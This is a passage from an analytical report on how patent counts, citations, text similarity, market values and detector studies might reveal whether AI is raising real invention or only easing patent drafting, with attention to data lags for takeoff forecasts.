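| Fast-DetectGPT | Whether the words are more probable than alternatives a model might have chosen | 61.3% |
| DetectGPT | Whether small changes make the text less probable | 80.5% |

The detectors still failed when Banerjee generated the AI texts with another model, adapted the models that score the text, and ran the detectors on a data-center chip with the larger models their developers had used. The detectors did even worse in three other fields (medicines, organic chemistry and wind turbines), where the average false-positive rate was 84.6%.

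This happens because patent attorneys have to repeat their terms. Article 84 of the European Patent Convention requires claims to be clear and concise, so a careful attorney uses the same term for the same part every time. A synonym could make a court think that the attorney meant a different part. Yoo and colleagues cite a trailer patent that claims "a second tubular member telescopically received within the first tubular member". After "the first tubular", almost any reader could guess that the next word is "member".

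*Who Wrote This?* (2026) describes an earlier study in which detectors also wrongly flagged English-test essays by non-native speakers, whose narrower vocabulary made the text more predictable. When researchers enriched the essays' vocabulary, the false-positive rate fell sharply. Many patents are translations, so both problems could affect them.

Banerjee also tried a simpler model that uses seven measures of linguistic complexity but not perplexity. It was right 74.0% of the time, 13 percentage points better than a comparable model using only perplexity, but it labeled 28.1% of the human texts as AI. If it was tested on equal numbers of human and AI texts, it must have caught about 76% of the AI ones.

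The model isn't accurate enough to judge a single application. If AI wrote 10% of a collection of patents, the model would flag about 33% of the collection, and fewer than one in four of the flagged patents would be AI-written.

Detection results can look better under easier conditions. *A statistical approach of distinguishing patent abstracts* (2026) compares 500 Taiwanese abstracts from 2020 with versions that ChatGPT wrote from the title or the original abstract. A few measures of word diversity separated the two groups about as well as a much larger neural network did. However, according to the study, the differences depend on how the AI texts were produced. Real applications are harder to classify because an attorney may write one paragraph, have a model write the next and then edit both.

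### Estimating the share without judging each document

An analyst who only wants to know how common AI drafting is doesn't need to identify individual documents. One option is to correct for a detector's known errors. With the rates from Banerjee's simpler model, if a share $f$ of the collection is flagged, the share written by AI is

$$\frac{f - 0.281}{0.761 - 0.281}$$

In the example above, this turns the 33% back into 10%. But the result is very sensitive to the false-positive rate. If that rate were 33.1% in this collection, five points higher than assumed, the formula would give 19%, nearly double the true share. An error that large is quite possible because writing styles differ between fields, countries and law firms.

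Another option is to measure how often certain words appear across the whole collection. *Monitoring AI-Modified Content at Scale* (2024) introduced one version of this for reviews of conference papers. The researchers gave a language model the instructions that human reviewers had received, measured which words it used more often than people did, and found the mix of human and AI writing that best fitted the real reviews. They first tested the method on collections where they knew the share of AI writing. The weakness is that the estimate depends on the choice of model and instructions. Two studies using this approach on the same computer science abstracts estimated the AI-assisted share at 18% and 35%.

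Holzwarth, González-Márquez and Kobak (2026), in *Most biomedical publications show signs of LLM-assisted writing*, avoid this by using only real papers. They start with 379 words that became unusually common after ChatGPT's release, such as "delves" and "potential". For each word, they extend the trend from 2018 to 2022 to estimate what share of papers would contain it today if nobody used AI. Call that share $p$ and the actual share $q$. The share of papers written with AI's help must then be at least

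$$\frac{q-p}{1-p}$$

In December 2025, the word "these" appeared in 50% of abstracts, compared with an expected 33%. Dividing the excess by the share of abstracts expected not to contain the word gives $0.17/0.67$, so at least 25% were AI-assisted. Tracking one word misses many AI-assisted papers because AI doesn't always use it, so Holzwarth and colleagues count papers that contain any word from a larger set. In simulations, this method's estimates were within two percentage points of the true share. For full papers published in December 2025, the estimate is 89%.

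An analyst could try the same method on patents, and it should work better than a detector because it compares patents with earlier patents. The legal style is already part of the expected frequency. But several details would need to change:

- **Length.** Almost every long document contains at least one of the marker words, which makes the estimate unstable. The human-written patents in the study by Chai and colleagues averaged more than 5,000 words, so it would be better to use short samples of equal length.
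- **Part of the document.** In samples of 255 words, Holzwarth and colleagues found signs of AI in 68% of discussion sections but only 32% of methods sections. Patent claims are even more formulaic than methods sections, so the background section of a patent is probably a better place to look.
- **Changes in legal style.** Attorneys alter their wording after an important court ruling, and a large law firm can change its template for thousands of applications at once. Either could look like a spread of AI.
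- **Separate baselines.** *AI evaluation may bias perceptions* (2026) compares a single baseline for all scientific papers with separate ones for each country and field, and runs both on papers from 2021, when any AI writing they detect should be a false alarm. A patent study should do the same for each patent office, field and original language.

The method also becomes less reliable over time, as people pick up words from AI or start to avoid them.

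Even a perfect estimate would show only how many applications AI helped to write, not how many exist because of it. A company whose attorneys draft everything with AI may be filing the same applications it would have filed anyway. Similarly, the biomedical figure does not mean that 89% of those papers exist because of AI.

### What happened to scientific papers

arXiv, a website where researchers post papers before peer review, shows what can happen when there is no fee to hold submissions back. It received 9,869 submissions in September 2016, 20,569 in September 2024 and 40,363 in September 2026, according to Boboris (2026), in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*. Growth therefore went from about 10% a year to about 40% a year. On 1 October 2026 arXiv limited each author to two new submissions a month and three under consideration at once, as a "stopgap" while it works out a longer-term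 policy.

Some of the increase clearly comes from writing becoming easier. Gault (2026) describes how arXiv's staff report more "thin papers of narrow scope" and more cases of researchers splitting one study into several papers, the scientific equivalent of filing several patent applications on one invention. Thomas Dietterich, who chairs arXiv's editorial advisory council, said that a fairly small proportion of authors were submitting large numbers of low-quality papers.

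But AI has also made research itself faster. Avasthi (2026), who opposes the cap, argues that a scientist with AI agents and laboratory automation can now get from a question to a result in days instead of months. Boboris also accepts that AI is making parts of research faster and easier. Submissions in arXiv's AI category grew more than sixfold in two years. We would expect research to speed up most in this field, because AI can write the code and run many of the experiments. But the field is also fashionable, and its researchers were early users of chatbots. We can't tell from the monthly totals how much each of these factors contributed.

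Worldwide patent applications grew by only 6% in 2025, more slowly than arXiv submissions. Filing and attorney fees probably explain part of the difference, but applicants also need to expect some commercial benefit, while researchers may gain from a longer list of publications. So arXiv's growth is a warning that easier writing can inflate a count, but patent applications won't necessarily grow as fast.

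The cap will also make arXiv's figures harder to interpret. If submissions level off in 2027, the new rule could be the cause rather than a slowdown in research. Patent offices could create the same problem by raising fees or restricting heavy filers, as China did with its campaign against "abnormal" applications.

### Cheap ideas

Using AI to write a patent application makes the application cheaper but doesn't change the invention. In *Patents after the Invention Machine*, de Rassenfosse (2026) argues that AI's more important effect is to drastically reduce the cost of producing one more candidate invention. He thinks the debate over whether a machine can be an inventor has distracted people from this.

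Patents exist partly to reward people for costly research. If an AI system can produce an idea for almost nothing, society may get that idea without offering a reward, and a patent would then restrict its use for no benefit. De Rassenfosse therefore asks whether AI-generated inventions should qualify for patents. He makes an exception for industries such as pharmaceuticals, where turning an idea into a product remains very expensive. One objection is that companies would keep unpatentable inventions secret. In an earlier presentation, *AI-Generated Inventions*, de Rassenfosse agreed that secrecy does harm, because others learn less and companies find it harder to trade technology. But he argued that no incentive is needed when a machine can invent cheaply and quickly.

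If governments followed this argument and refused patents on AI-generated inventions, patent counts could fall because AI had become good at inventing.

For now, AI raises the number of patent applications by making it easier both to generate ideas and to draft applications. Only generating ideas is a form of automated invention, and even then someone still has to test whether the idea works.

The hypothetical company from the start of this section shows how hard it can be to tell AI's help with drafting from its help with research. In the last two rows of the table below, AI helps with research instead of drafting, and drafting costs the same as before.

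| | Inventions | Applications | Expected value of all applications |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 100 | 30 | $2 million |
| Cheaper drafting | 100 | 55 | $2.25 million |
| More inventions of the usual quality | 183 | 55 | $3.7 million |
| More inventions, mostly weak | 200 | 55 | $2.4 million |

In the last row, AI adds 100 inventions, but only 25 are worth filing, at about $16,000 each. All three changes produce the same number of applications. Information about value would identify the third row, but the last row would still look almost the same as cheaper drafting, even though AI had doubled the number of inventions. To tell those two apart, an analyst would have to compare fields where AI drafts equally well but helps researchers to different degrees.

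## Separating more invention from more filing

Economists faced a similar problem in the 1990s. American inventors had filed between 40,000 and 80,000 patent applications a year from 1900 to 1980, but the number then rose suddenly, to about 120,000 by 1995. Kortum and Lerner (1997), in *Stronger Protection or Technological Revolution*, asked whether Americans were inventing more or only filing more. They listed the possible explanations, worked out what each one predicted, and looked for data on which the predictions differed. An analyst studying AI could use the same method.

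### The American patent surge of the 1980s and 1990s

The obvious possible cause of the rise in patenting was the new patent appeals court created in 1982. Before 1980, appeals courts upheld 62% of rulings that a patent was valid and infringed, compared with 90% between 1982 and 1990 (Jaffe 1999, *The U.S. Patent System in Transition*). A patent that is more likely to survive in court is worth more, so firms might have started to patent inventions they would once have left unpatented.

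Kortum and Lerner compared this "friendly court" explanation with three others.

| Explanation | What it predicts | What the data showed |
|---|---|---|
| Friendly court: US patents became more valuable | Foreigners also file more in the United States, and Americans don't file more abroad | Foreigners' US filings kept growing but didn't speed up, and Americans did file more abroad |
| Regulatory capture: large firms got the rules changed in their favor | Large, established patent owners account for most of the rise | New firms and firms with few earlier patents increased their share |
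| Fertile technology: a few new fields offered more to invent | Growth is concentrated in fields such as biotechnology and computing | Patenting sped up in about 70% of technical classes |
| More productive research | Growth is spread across fields and firms, and Americans file more both at home and abroad | All of this happened |

They also checked how often applications succeeded. If firms had started filing on weaker inventions, examiners should have rejected a larger share of applications, but American inventors' success rate did not fall.

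Kortum and Lerner concluded that American innovation really had increased, because firms had become better at managing research. A summary of the paper, NBER's *Stronger Protection or Technological Revolution* (1998), adds that firms were using computers in the research itself and had moved toward more applied work. The computer explanation is an early version of the claim people now make about AI.

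Kortum and Lerner had no direct measure of research productivity, so they reached their conclusion by ruling out the alternatives. It is therefore only as reliable as the tests they used. The test of the friendly court assumes that foreign and American firms would respond to the court in similar ways. But a Japanese company might already have been filing all its best inventions in the United States, leaving it with fewer additional ones to file. Danguy and colleagues also found that companies were seeking protection in more countries from the early 1990s, so Americans could have filed more abroad without inventing more.

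The move toward applied research could also increase the number of patents even if researchers made no more discoveries overall, because applied work produces more discoveries that a firm can patent.

The timing doesn't fit well either. Jaffe points out that American R&D spending began to rise about a decade before patenting did, although a firm's patents usually respond to its spending with little delay. If research had become more productive in the 1970s, patents should have risen within a few years.

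### The same patents, sorted by firm

Hall (2004), in *Exploring the Patent Explosion*, examined the surge again and reached a different conclusion. She found a sharp break in 1984, when growth in successful US applications jumped from an average of 0.3% a year to 6.9%. To find the source, she used a simple formula:

$$g_t = \sum_i s_{i,t-1} \, g_{i,t}$$

Here $g_t$ is the growth of all patents in year $t$, $g_{i,t}$ is the growth of group $i$, and $s_{i,t-1}$ is that group's share of patents the year before. If electronics had 40% of patents last year and grows by 10% this year, it contributes four percentage points to total growth.

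When Hall grouped American patents by technology, she found growth in every group, much as Kortum and Lerner had, although the break in 1984 was unclear for chemicals and drugs. But when she grouped them by the industry of the firm that owned them, essentially all of the jump came from firms in electronics, computing and instruments. Growth across many technologies could therefore come from one industry. For example, a chip maker that patents a cleaning solvent adds a patent to chemistry, even if chemical companies file no more than before.

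Hall thinks the electronics industry changed its patent strategy, which fits chip makers' race to build up patent collections. But her industry figures cover only publicly listed firms, so they leave out many of the new firms that Kortum and Lerner found. Electronics firms may also have been the first to use computers in their research. If so, their patents would have risen first whether the cause was more invention or more filing.

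Cook (2007), in *On Understanding the Increase in U.S. Patent Litigation*, tested friendlier courts and more productive research together as explanations and found support for both. That combination seems to me the most plausible explanation for the older surge, and a rise caused by AI is likely to be a mixture too.

### What each explanation predicts for AI

The number of patents could rise over the next few years because AI does more of the research, because it makes applications cheaper to draft, because governments pay for filings, or because firms accumulate patents to use against rivals. These causes should affect patent records in different ways.

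| What to check | AI does more research | AI makes drafting cheaper | Governments pay for patents | Firms build patent collections |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fastest-growing fields | Those where AI can do most of the research | Those where drafting was a large part of the cost | Those that the government favors | Those where one product uses many patents, such as electronics |
| Filings abroad | Rise about as fast as filings at home | Rise more slowly, because foreign fees remain | Change little, unless the government pays for them too | Rise where rivals make or sell products |
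| Patents per inventor | Rise | Rise | Rise | Rise |
| Citations per patent | Stay level | Fall | Fall | Fall, if firms patent minor inventions |
| Share of applications granted | Stays level | Falls, if examiners notice the weaker inventions | Falls, unless applicants narrow their claims | Stays fairly level, because the firms have experienced attorneys |
| Share of patents renewed | Stays level | Falls | Falls once the payments stop | Stays high, because a large collection is useful in negotiations |

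Patents per inventor seems to be the closest measure of research productivity, but it rises in every column. A rise means that a firm didn't get its extra patents just by hiring more inventors, but those inventors could have either had more ideas or filed more applications for each idea.

The first column applies only if the inventions AI adds are about as good as the rest. If most are weak, citations and renewals will fall, as they would if AI had only made drafting cheaper. The grant rate is also less informative than it was for Kortum and Lerner, since a language model can write a convincing description of something that doesn't work. The comparison between fields is therefore the most useful test, but it needs a better measure than a simple count, in which a thousand trivial patents would outweigh a hundred important ones.

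### Weighting patents by citations

The most common correction gives more weight to patents that later patents cite. One version is

$$W_t = \sum_{j \in t} (1 + C_j)$$

where $W_t$ is the weighted count for year $t$ and $C_j$ is the number of citations that patent $j$ receives in its first five years. The 1 ensures that an uncited patent still counts for something. Suppose a field produces 100 patents a year with an average of 8 citations each, which gives a weighted count of 900. Firms then file another 100 that average one citation each. The simple count doubles, but the weighted count rises by only 22%, to 1,100.

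Citations can reveal a change in patent quality, as they did for American universities. The universities' patents per dollar of research more than tripled between 1980 and 1997. Before 1980, their patents were cited significantly more often than similar patents from elsewhere, but by 1988 the difference had disappeared. Jaffe reports that the share of university patents with no citations in their first five years rose from 10% in 1975 to 43% in 1987. Part of the decline in quality came from universities that were new to patenting, but quality also fell at the leading ones.

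Patents per research dollar rose even faster at the US Department of Energy's national laboratories, more than quadrupling between 1980 and 1993, without a fall in citations. Jaffe suggests that universities looked harder for patentable inventions in the research they were already doing, while the laboratories may have moved into more commercial areas. Researchers may not have become more productive in either case, but the universities' extra patents look much more like extra filing.

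Citations are a crude measure of importance, though. In 2002 a five-year-old boy received a US patent on a method of swinging on a swing. Kelly, Papanikolaou and colleagues (2020) point out in *Measuring Technological Innovation over the Long Run* that by 2018 it had 11 citations, including some from patents on proteins that bind to DNA. The typical US patent granted since 1947 has three citations after ten years. Patent examiners had added many of the swing patent's citations.

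More filing can also inflate citation weights. If easier drafting doubles the number of applications in a field, twice as many documents can cite the older patents. Analysts often correct for this by dividing each patent's citations by the average for its field and year. But the average patent then scores 1 in every year, so the corrected figures can't show whether patents as a whole have become better or worse.

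### Looking for new ideas in the text

Kelly and colleagues compare the wording of patents instead of using citations. They regard a patent as important if it differs from earlier patents but resembles later ones. Their data cover more than nine million US patents from 1840 to 2010.

1. **Weight the words.** Each word in a patent gets a score for how often it appears there, multiplied by

$$\log\left(\frac{\text{earlier patents}}{1 + \text{earlier patents that contain the word}}\right)$$

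Common words such as "process" get little weight. "Alternating current" gets a lot of weight in Nikola Tesla's 1888 motor patent, because few earlier patents had used the phrase.

2. **Compare each pair of patents.** The similarity $\rho_{i,j}$ runs from 0, for two patents with no words in common, to 1, for two that use the same words in the same proportions. Both patents get the word weights from the date of the earlier one. Otherwise Tesla's phrase would lose its weight just because so many later inventors used it.

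3. **Compare the past with the future.** For patent $j$, they add up its similarity to the patents of the previous five years, $BS_j$, and to the patents of a chosen number of later years, $FS_j$. Its importance is

$$q_j = \frac{FS_j}{BS_j}$$

They call the top 10% of patents breakthroughs and count how many appear each year. To test the measure, they made a list of about 250 historically important patents, which on average scored higher than about three quarters of all patents. But the method missed some famous inventions, including Morse code and pasteurization, which both scored in the bottom fifth.

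Kelly and colleagues acknowledge that a field's patents can look influential when the propensity to patent in that field rises. Suppose a patent has a similarity of 0.1 to each of 1,000 patents from the previous five years and to each of 1,000 from the next five. Both sums are 100, so their ratio, $q$, is 1. If firms file 2,000 patents in the later period, $q$ becomes 2, even though the later patents are no more similar to the original patent than the earlier ones. Averaging the similarities instead of summing them would remove this problem.

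AI drafting could also make some patents look like breakthroughs because of their style. If many attorneys begin to use the same language model, their applications may share words that were rare in older patents, and the method gives rare words extra weight. The first AI-drafted applications would then differ from earlier patents and resemble later ones, which is the pattern the method treats as a breakthrough.

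Newer language models might help, because they can compare meanings as well as words. *Patent Text and Long-Run Innovation Dynamics* (2024) finds that they match people's judgments of patent similarity significantly better than older methods based on word frequency do. An analyst would still have to check that the models don't rate patents as similar because they share a writing style rather than an idea.

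### Asking the stock market

Investors also judge patents, and they have money at stake. Kogan, Papanikolaou and colleagues (2017), in *Technological Innovation, Resource Allocation, and Growth*, estimate a patent's value from what happens to the owner's share price in the days after the patent office grants it. In outline, the value of each patent is

$$\text{value} = \frac{1}{1-\pi} \times \frac{v \times M}{N}$$

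- $v$ is the part of the change in share price that they attribute to the patent news, after a statistical model has filtered out other news.
- $M$ is the company's total market value.
- $N$ is the number of patents the company receives that day.
- $\pi$ is the probability investors had already given to the grant. If they thought it 50% likely, the price moves by only half the patent's value, so the estimate has to be doubled.

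Suppose a company is worth $100 billion, receives 10 patents in a day, and its value rises 0.02% because of them. If investors had thought each grant was 50% likely, each patent is worth about $4 million.

This method helps separate invention from filing. If a company splits one invention into five patents and investors recognize this, the same gain is divided among more patents and the total value doesn't change. The estimates are also in dollars, which makes them easier to compare between industries with different patenting habits.

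But a patent can be valuable to its owner without being much of an invention, because it may simply keep competitors out. The method also works only for firms with traded shares, so it leaves out universities and private start-ups. Kogan and colleagues could link traded firms to just 31% of the US patents granted since 1926.

An AI boom in the stock market would also make a company's patents appear more valuable, even if its research had not improved. If enthusiasm for AI tripled the company's market value and its shares still rose by 0.02% on the day, each patent would appear to be worth $12 million instead of $4 million.

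### Testing WIPO's generative AI figures

Some checks need only published totals. WIPO counts generative AI patent families by the year they became public, and two simple corrections change the apparent growth considerably.

| Generative AI patent families | 2023 | 2025 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worldwide | About 14,000 | 37,808 | 2.7-fold |
| Worldwide, without SoftBank | About 14,000 | About 34,800 | 2.5-fold |
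| International families only | 1,931 | 3,297 | 1.7-fold |
| Inventors in Japan | 398 | 3,835 | 9.6-fold |
| Inventors in Japan, without SoftBank | 398 | About 850 | 2.1-fold |

SoftBank, which began to file in bulk in 2023, accounts for about 87% of Japan's increase but only about an eighth of the world's. So removing it changes the story for Japan completely, while worldwide growth remains fast. (The calculation assumes that all 2,985 of its families appeared in 2025 and had inventors in Japan, which is close to WIPO's description.)

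Removing a company only because its filings had grown unusually fast would be unfair, since doing this repeatedly could make almost any increase disappear. It would be better to choose a rule before looking at the results, such as leaving out the ten largest filers in every year or reporting the growth of the typical firm. If AI were making research more productive across an industry, many firms should be filing more. But a real advance might also begin at one or two companies, and leaving out the largest filers could hide it.

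The slower growth of international families is harder to interpret. Their share of the total fell from about 14% in 2023 to 9% in 2025. WIPO partly attributes the low share to China, whose applicants file mostly at home. That doesn't explain the fall, because China's generative AI families grew at almost the same rate as the world's.

Part of the fall comes from timing. An applicant often files at home first and adds other countries later, so a single-country family may still become international. The PCT deadline for choosing other countries comes a year after publication, so many families published in 2025 could still look domestic in early 2026, unless the analyst treated the PCT publication as a second jurisdiction. Families from 2023 have had two more years to add countries.

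If 14% of the 2025 families eventually become international, the final count will be about 5,200. The current count of 3,297 would then be 37% too low, and delay would explain the whole gap. If few more families become international, most of the gap will remain. The true growth is therefore probably between 1.7-fold and 2.7-fold. An analyst could narrow this range by comparing families at the same age, for example by counting how many from each year had become international within 12 months of first publication.

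### India's applications at home and abroad

The gap was much larger in India in 2025. Its patent applications rose by 37.5%, or about 28,700, according to Xinhua. But WIPO reports that PCT applications from India fell by 32.4%, the steepest decline among the 20 largest countries of origin. PCT applications worldwide rose slightly.

If Indian companies had made many more valuable inventions, PCT applications would probably have risen at least a little. The lag of up to a year between a first filing and a PCT application doesn't explain the fall, because applicants in India had also filed 12,274 more applications in 2024 than in 2023, according to WIPO.

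The PCT is only a partial check. In 2024 just 30.6% of India's applications abroad went through it, compared with 53.3% worldwide. The rest were filed directly with each country, so a shift toward direct filing could make PCT applications fall even if interest in foreign markets did not. India also files far fewer PCT applications than the leading countries, so a few large companies could have caused much of the change. Counting Indian applications at the American and European patent offices would help to settle this.

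It would also help to know who filed the extra domestic applications. Figures for Ayush, the Indian government's term for traditional medicine, show how much this can matter. Applications in this small field grew from 63 in fiscal year 2015 to 590 in fiscal year 2026, according to IANS's *Ayush patent filings in India surge eightfold over decade* (2026).

| Type of applicant | Applications | Grants | Grants as a share of applications |
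|---|---|---|---|
| Companies and other entities | 700 | 176 | 25% |
| Individuals | 2,113 | 398 | 19% |
| Educational institutions | 995 | 88 | 9% |

The low figure for educational institutions could mean that their inventions are weaker, or that they filed more recently and are still waiting for a decision. To tell which, an analyst would have to follow applications from the same year until the patent office had decided all of them. A field this small can't explain the national increase, but the same breakdown for all of India would show whether companies accounted for it.

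### Checking patents against trials and products

Clinical trials, product launches and measured improvements in performance are useful checks on patent counts, because they take more than text to produce, whereas a language model can write a patent application in minutes. If AI has sped up battery research, for example, batteries should eventually store more energy per kilogram or cost less.

This kind of check needs figures for both the start and the end of the period. IANS's *India-origin pharma patents jump four-fold, innovation pipeline tops 1,095* (2026) reports that Indian pharmaceutical patent families more than quadrupled in a decade, and that the country's drug pipeline has grown to more than 1,095 programs at 195 companies. The size of the pipeline suggests that real research lies behind at least some of the patents. But to test whether the two grew together, an analyst would need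 the pipeline's size ten years ago. The number of drugs that reached human trials would be a better measure, since companies can easily announce a program.

A rise in drug trials supports the view that invention has increased, but the lack of a rise is weak evidence against it, because companies may have more promising drugs than they can afford to test. Product counts can also become unreliable for the same reason as patent counts. AI makes simple software easy to produce, so we may learn little about research from a surge of new apps.

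### A regression across fields

Kortum and Lerner had to infer higher research productivity from the failure of other explanations. With AI, an analyst can test for it more directly, because AI can do much more of the research in some fields than in others. The following model compares these fields before and after capable tools arrive:

$$E[P_{f,t}] = \exp\left(\alpha_f + \tau_t + \beta R_f T_t + \gamma D_f T_t + \theta \ln S_{f,t}\right)$$

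- $P_{f,t}$ is the number of international patent families in field $f$ with a priority date in year $t$, and $E$ means its expected value.
- $\alpha_f$ accounts for the field's usual level of patenting.
- $\tau_t$ accounts for anything that affects all fields equally in a given year, such as a recession.
- $R_f$ is the field's research exposure, the share of its research time that goes to tasks AI can do. It runs from 0 to 1.
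- $D_f$ is its drafting exposure, the share of the cost of a patent application that AI drafting can remove. It also runs from 0 to 1.
- $T_t$ is 0 before capable AI tools arrive and 1 afterward.
- $S_{f,t}$ is the field's R&D spending, after inflation, and $\theta$ measures how strongly patents respond to it.
- $\beta$ is the extra growth linked to research exposure, and $\gamma$ is the extra growth linked to drafting exposure.

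The two exposure measures have to come from outside the patent data. For $R_f$, researchers in each field could list the steps in a typical project and how long each takes, and the analyst could test which steps current AI systems can do. For $D_f$, patent attorneys could compare the time they spend on applications with and without AI. The analyst should finalize both sets of scores before looking at any patent counts.

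Four invented fields show how the model separates the two effects. Spending is constant, and no other changes affect patenting.

| Field | Research exposure | Drafting exposure | Growth in patents |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 0.2 | 42% |
| B | 0.6 | 0.6 | 57% |
| C | 0.2 | 0.6 | 28% |
| D | 0.2 | 0.2 | 16% |

Fields A and D have the same drafting exposure, so drafting can't explain why A grew faster. Dividing 1.42 by 1.16 gives 1.22, a gap of 22%, which corresponds to a $\beta$ of 0.5. Comparing C with D in the same way gives a $\gamma$ of 0.25. An analyst who looked only at B would see growth of 57% but couldn't tell how much of it came from drafting.

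A positive $\beta$ would be a convincing signal of research automation if it also passed these tests:

- The fields with high research exposure were not already growing faster before the tools arrived.
- The result survives when the analyst leaves out the largest filers under a rule chosen in advance.
- Citations per patent hold up in the exposed fields, once enough time has passed to count them.
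- Trials, products or performance improve faster in those fields too.

If only $\gamma$ were positive, the rise would look like the result of cheaper drafting. If both were close to zero while total patents rose, the cause probably affected all fields alike.

A positive $\beta$ could be misleading even if it passed most of the tests, mainly because research exposure and drafting exposure may be closely related. Software, for example, probably scores high on both. If the two scores had a correlation of 0.9, the uncertainty in $\beta$ would be about 2.3 times as large as with unrelated scores. To separate their effects, the analyst would need enough fields like A and C, where one kind of exposure is high and the other is low.

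Differences in timing could help separate the two. AlphaFold 2's predicted protein shapes became available in 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT. A rise in related drug patents during that gap could not have come from chatbots drafting applications. To use such differences, the analyst could replace $R_f T_t$ with a score for each field that changes every year as AI becomes able to do more of that field's research.

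Fields where people expect AI to do well may also attract more investment, and so produce more patents even if AI contributes nothing. Controlling for R&D spending helps correct for this. But if firms spend more because AI makes research more rewarding, the control also removes part of AI's real effect, so the model is worth running both with and without it.

A legal change that affects one field can also look like a rise in invention. Hall reports that US drug patent applications rose by 45% in 1995 and fell by 45% in 1996, because companies hurried to file before a change in how long patents last. A new research tool for chemists released in early 1995 would have looked like a huge success for a year. Comparing the same field in several countries would expose many of these cases, since a rule change usually affects one country's patent office while a good research tool spreads across borders.

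Researchers may also move between fields. If biologists leave areas where AI helps little for areas where it helps more, the exposed fields will grow and the others will shrink, so $\beta$ will be positive even if the total number of inventions stays the same. The analyst should therefore check whether patents in the less exposed fields fell.

The model can also miss real automation. If AI sped up research equally in every field, $\tau_t$ would absorb the whole effect and $\beta$ would be zero. If the firms that gained most from AI kept their new methods secret, patents in the most exposed fields might grow little or even decline.

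## Whether patent data arrive in time for takeoff forecasts

To compare fields before and after capable AI tools arrived, an analyst needs a few years of patents filed after the tools arrived. Patent offices keep new applications confidential for about 18 months, so the most recent filings are always missing. A forecaster who thinks a takeoff could begin within a year or two may not be able to wait for enough data.

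### Ahead of products but behind research

Bosworth and Cardenas Rubio (2026), in *AI Skills for Life and Work*, a study for the British government, treat patents as a "leading indicator" of the skills employers will need. They argue that companies file applications before a technology is in wide use. They searched US applications from 2014 to 2023 for 41 AI terms and found that the AI-related share rose from 5.2% to 20.3%.

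The argument works well for planning education. Suppose a company applies for a patent on a surgical robot in 2021 and starts to sell it in 2026. Hospitals will then need people who can run the robot, so a university that reads the application in 2023 still has a few years to set up a course.

For example, engineers developing a hospital robot apply for a patent after they have done most of the inventing but before the robot reaches a hospital. Patents can therefore lead sales, jobs and productivity while lagging behind research, which is the step a takeoff forecaster wants to know about.

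The study's keyword counts show how large the lag can be. Of the 65,852 AI-related applications it counted for January to November 2023, the first year after ChatGPT's release, 39,634 mention machine learning and only 122 mention large language models. Bosworth and Cardenas Rubio appear to have counted applications by publication date, since a count by filing date would have been nearly empty for 2023. If so, most of these applications describe inventions from mid-2021 to mid-2022, before ChatGPT existed. Those inventions were about four years old when the study came out in January 2026.

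### A research speed-up in January 2026

Suppose AI tools start speeding up research at a battery company in January 2026. Projects that used to take a year now take six months, so the first extra inventions are ready in July. The company's attorneys spend two months on the applications and file them at the start of September.

| Date | What happens | What an outsider can learn from patent records |
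|---|---|---|
| January 2026 | Research speeds up | Nothing |
| September 2026 | The company files its first extra applications | A slightly higher total for the whole patent office, some weeks later |
| March 2028 | The office publishes these applications | What the inventions are and who made them |
| July 2028 | A US examiner responds for the first time | An early hint of whether the claims will survive |
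| Late 2028 to 2034 | Patent offices decide whether to grant the patents | Which applications succeeded |
| February 2029 | The last applications from the first full year become public | Whether the rise lasted |
| March 2033 | The first applications have been public for five years | How often later patents cite them |

(The July 2028 date assumes a wait of 22.6 months, the average for fiscal year 2025 according to Wolf Greenfield's *2025 USPTO Recap*, from an American law firm.)

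An outsider could therefore read the first extra applications 26 months after the speed-up began, and a full year of them after about three years. Faster research shortens only the delay before filing. If AI had finished the battery projects in a single day, the company could have filed in March 2026, but the applications would have stayed confidential until September 2027. As research gets faster, more progress also goes unseen during those 18 months. A field moving at twice its old speed would do what used to be three years of work in that time.

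Some applications become public sooner because applicants can request early publication, as is common in China. These applications could give a first hint. But applicants who request early publication may not be typical, so an analyst should compare them only with earlier applicants who did the same.

ChatGPT was released in November 2022, and WIPO finds that the resulting wave of research appeared in the generative AI patent data for 2024 and 2025. Even 2024 may be too early, because growth that year was about a third, below the average of 43% a year since 2014. Growth did not exceed that average until 2025, so an analyst watching the growth rate would have seen nothing unusual until the 2025 figures came out, more than three years after the release.

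That analyst would at least have known when to start watching, but a company that starts using AI heavily in its own research may not announce it.

### Estimating the patents that are missing

A chart of patents by priority date nearly always drops at its right-hand edge, even when invention is growing. This is truncation, the undercounting of recent years because their patents are not yet published, granted or cited. The usual correction scales up what is visible:

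$$\text{estimated total} = \frac{\text{patents visible so far}}{F(k)}$$

$F(k)$ is the share of eventual grants that applications from earlier years had produced $k$ years after filing. If applications filed in 2022 have led to 12,000 grants after three years, and 60% of grants usually come within three years, the estimated eventual total is 12,000 / 0.6 = 20,000.

This correction works only if patent offices keep to their usual pace, and the US office has slowed. According to the USPTO's *FY 2025 Agency Financial Report*, the average wait for an examiner's first response rose from 14.8 months at the end of 2020 to 20.5 months in January 2025. If slower examination meant that only 50% of eventual grants had been issued after three years, the real total would be 24,000 and the corrected estimate would be a sixth too low.

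The opposite mistake, overestimating invention, is now more likely. The USPTO (2026) announced that it had hired examiners and cut their other duties, and that its backlog of unexamined applications had fallen from 837,928 in January 2025 to 776,995 in April 2026. Faster examination brings grants forward, so an analyst who still used the old value of $F(k)$ could mistake the earlier grants for an increase in invention.

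The estimates are also least reliable for the newest patents. If 2,000 grants are visible and we take $F(k)$ to be 10%, the formula gives a total of 20,000, but if $F(k)$ is actually 8%, the total is 25,000. For applications still in their confidential period, no grants are visible and $F(k)$ is close to zero, so the formula can't give a useful estimate.

Forecasters could fill some of this gap with estimates based on other data, such as companies' R&D spending. But those estimates would assume that each dollar of research still leads to the usual number of patents. AI might change that relationship, so the estimates would leave out the effect forecasters are looking for.

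### Counting applications before anyone can read them

Patent offices count applications long before publishing them. The USPTO received 475,223 new applications in the year to 30 September 2025, up 2.0%, and gave the figure in a report dated 5 December. The Japan Patent Office releases monthly totals. The battery company's applications from September 2026 would be included in such figures by about the end of the year, some 15 months before the applications themselves were published.

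The totals combine all fields, which can hide AI's effect on a few of them. Growth of 2.0% amounted to only about 9,300 applications. If AI raised filings by 10% in fields that make up a tenth of the total, it would add about 4,750 applications, which an analyst could easily mistake for ordinary growth. One large filer can also dominate the figures, and this may prove to be the reason for the surge in Japan in December 2025.

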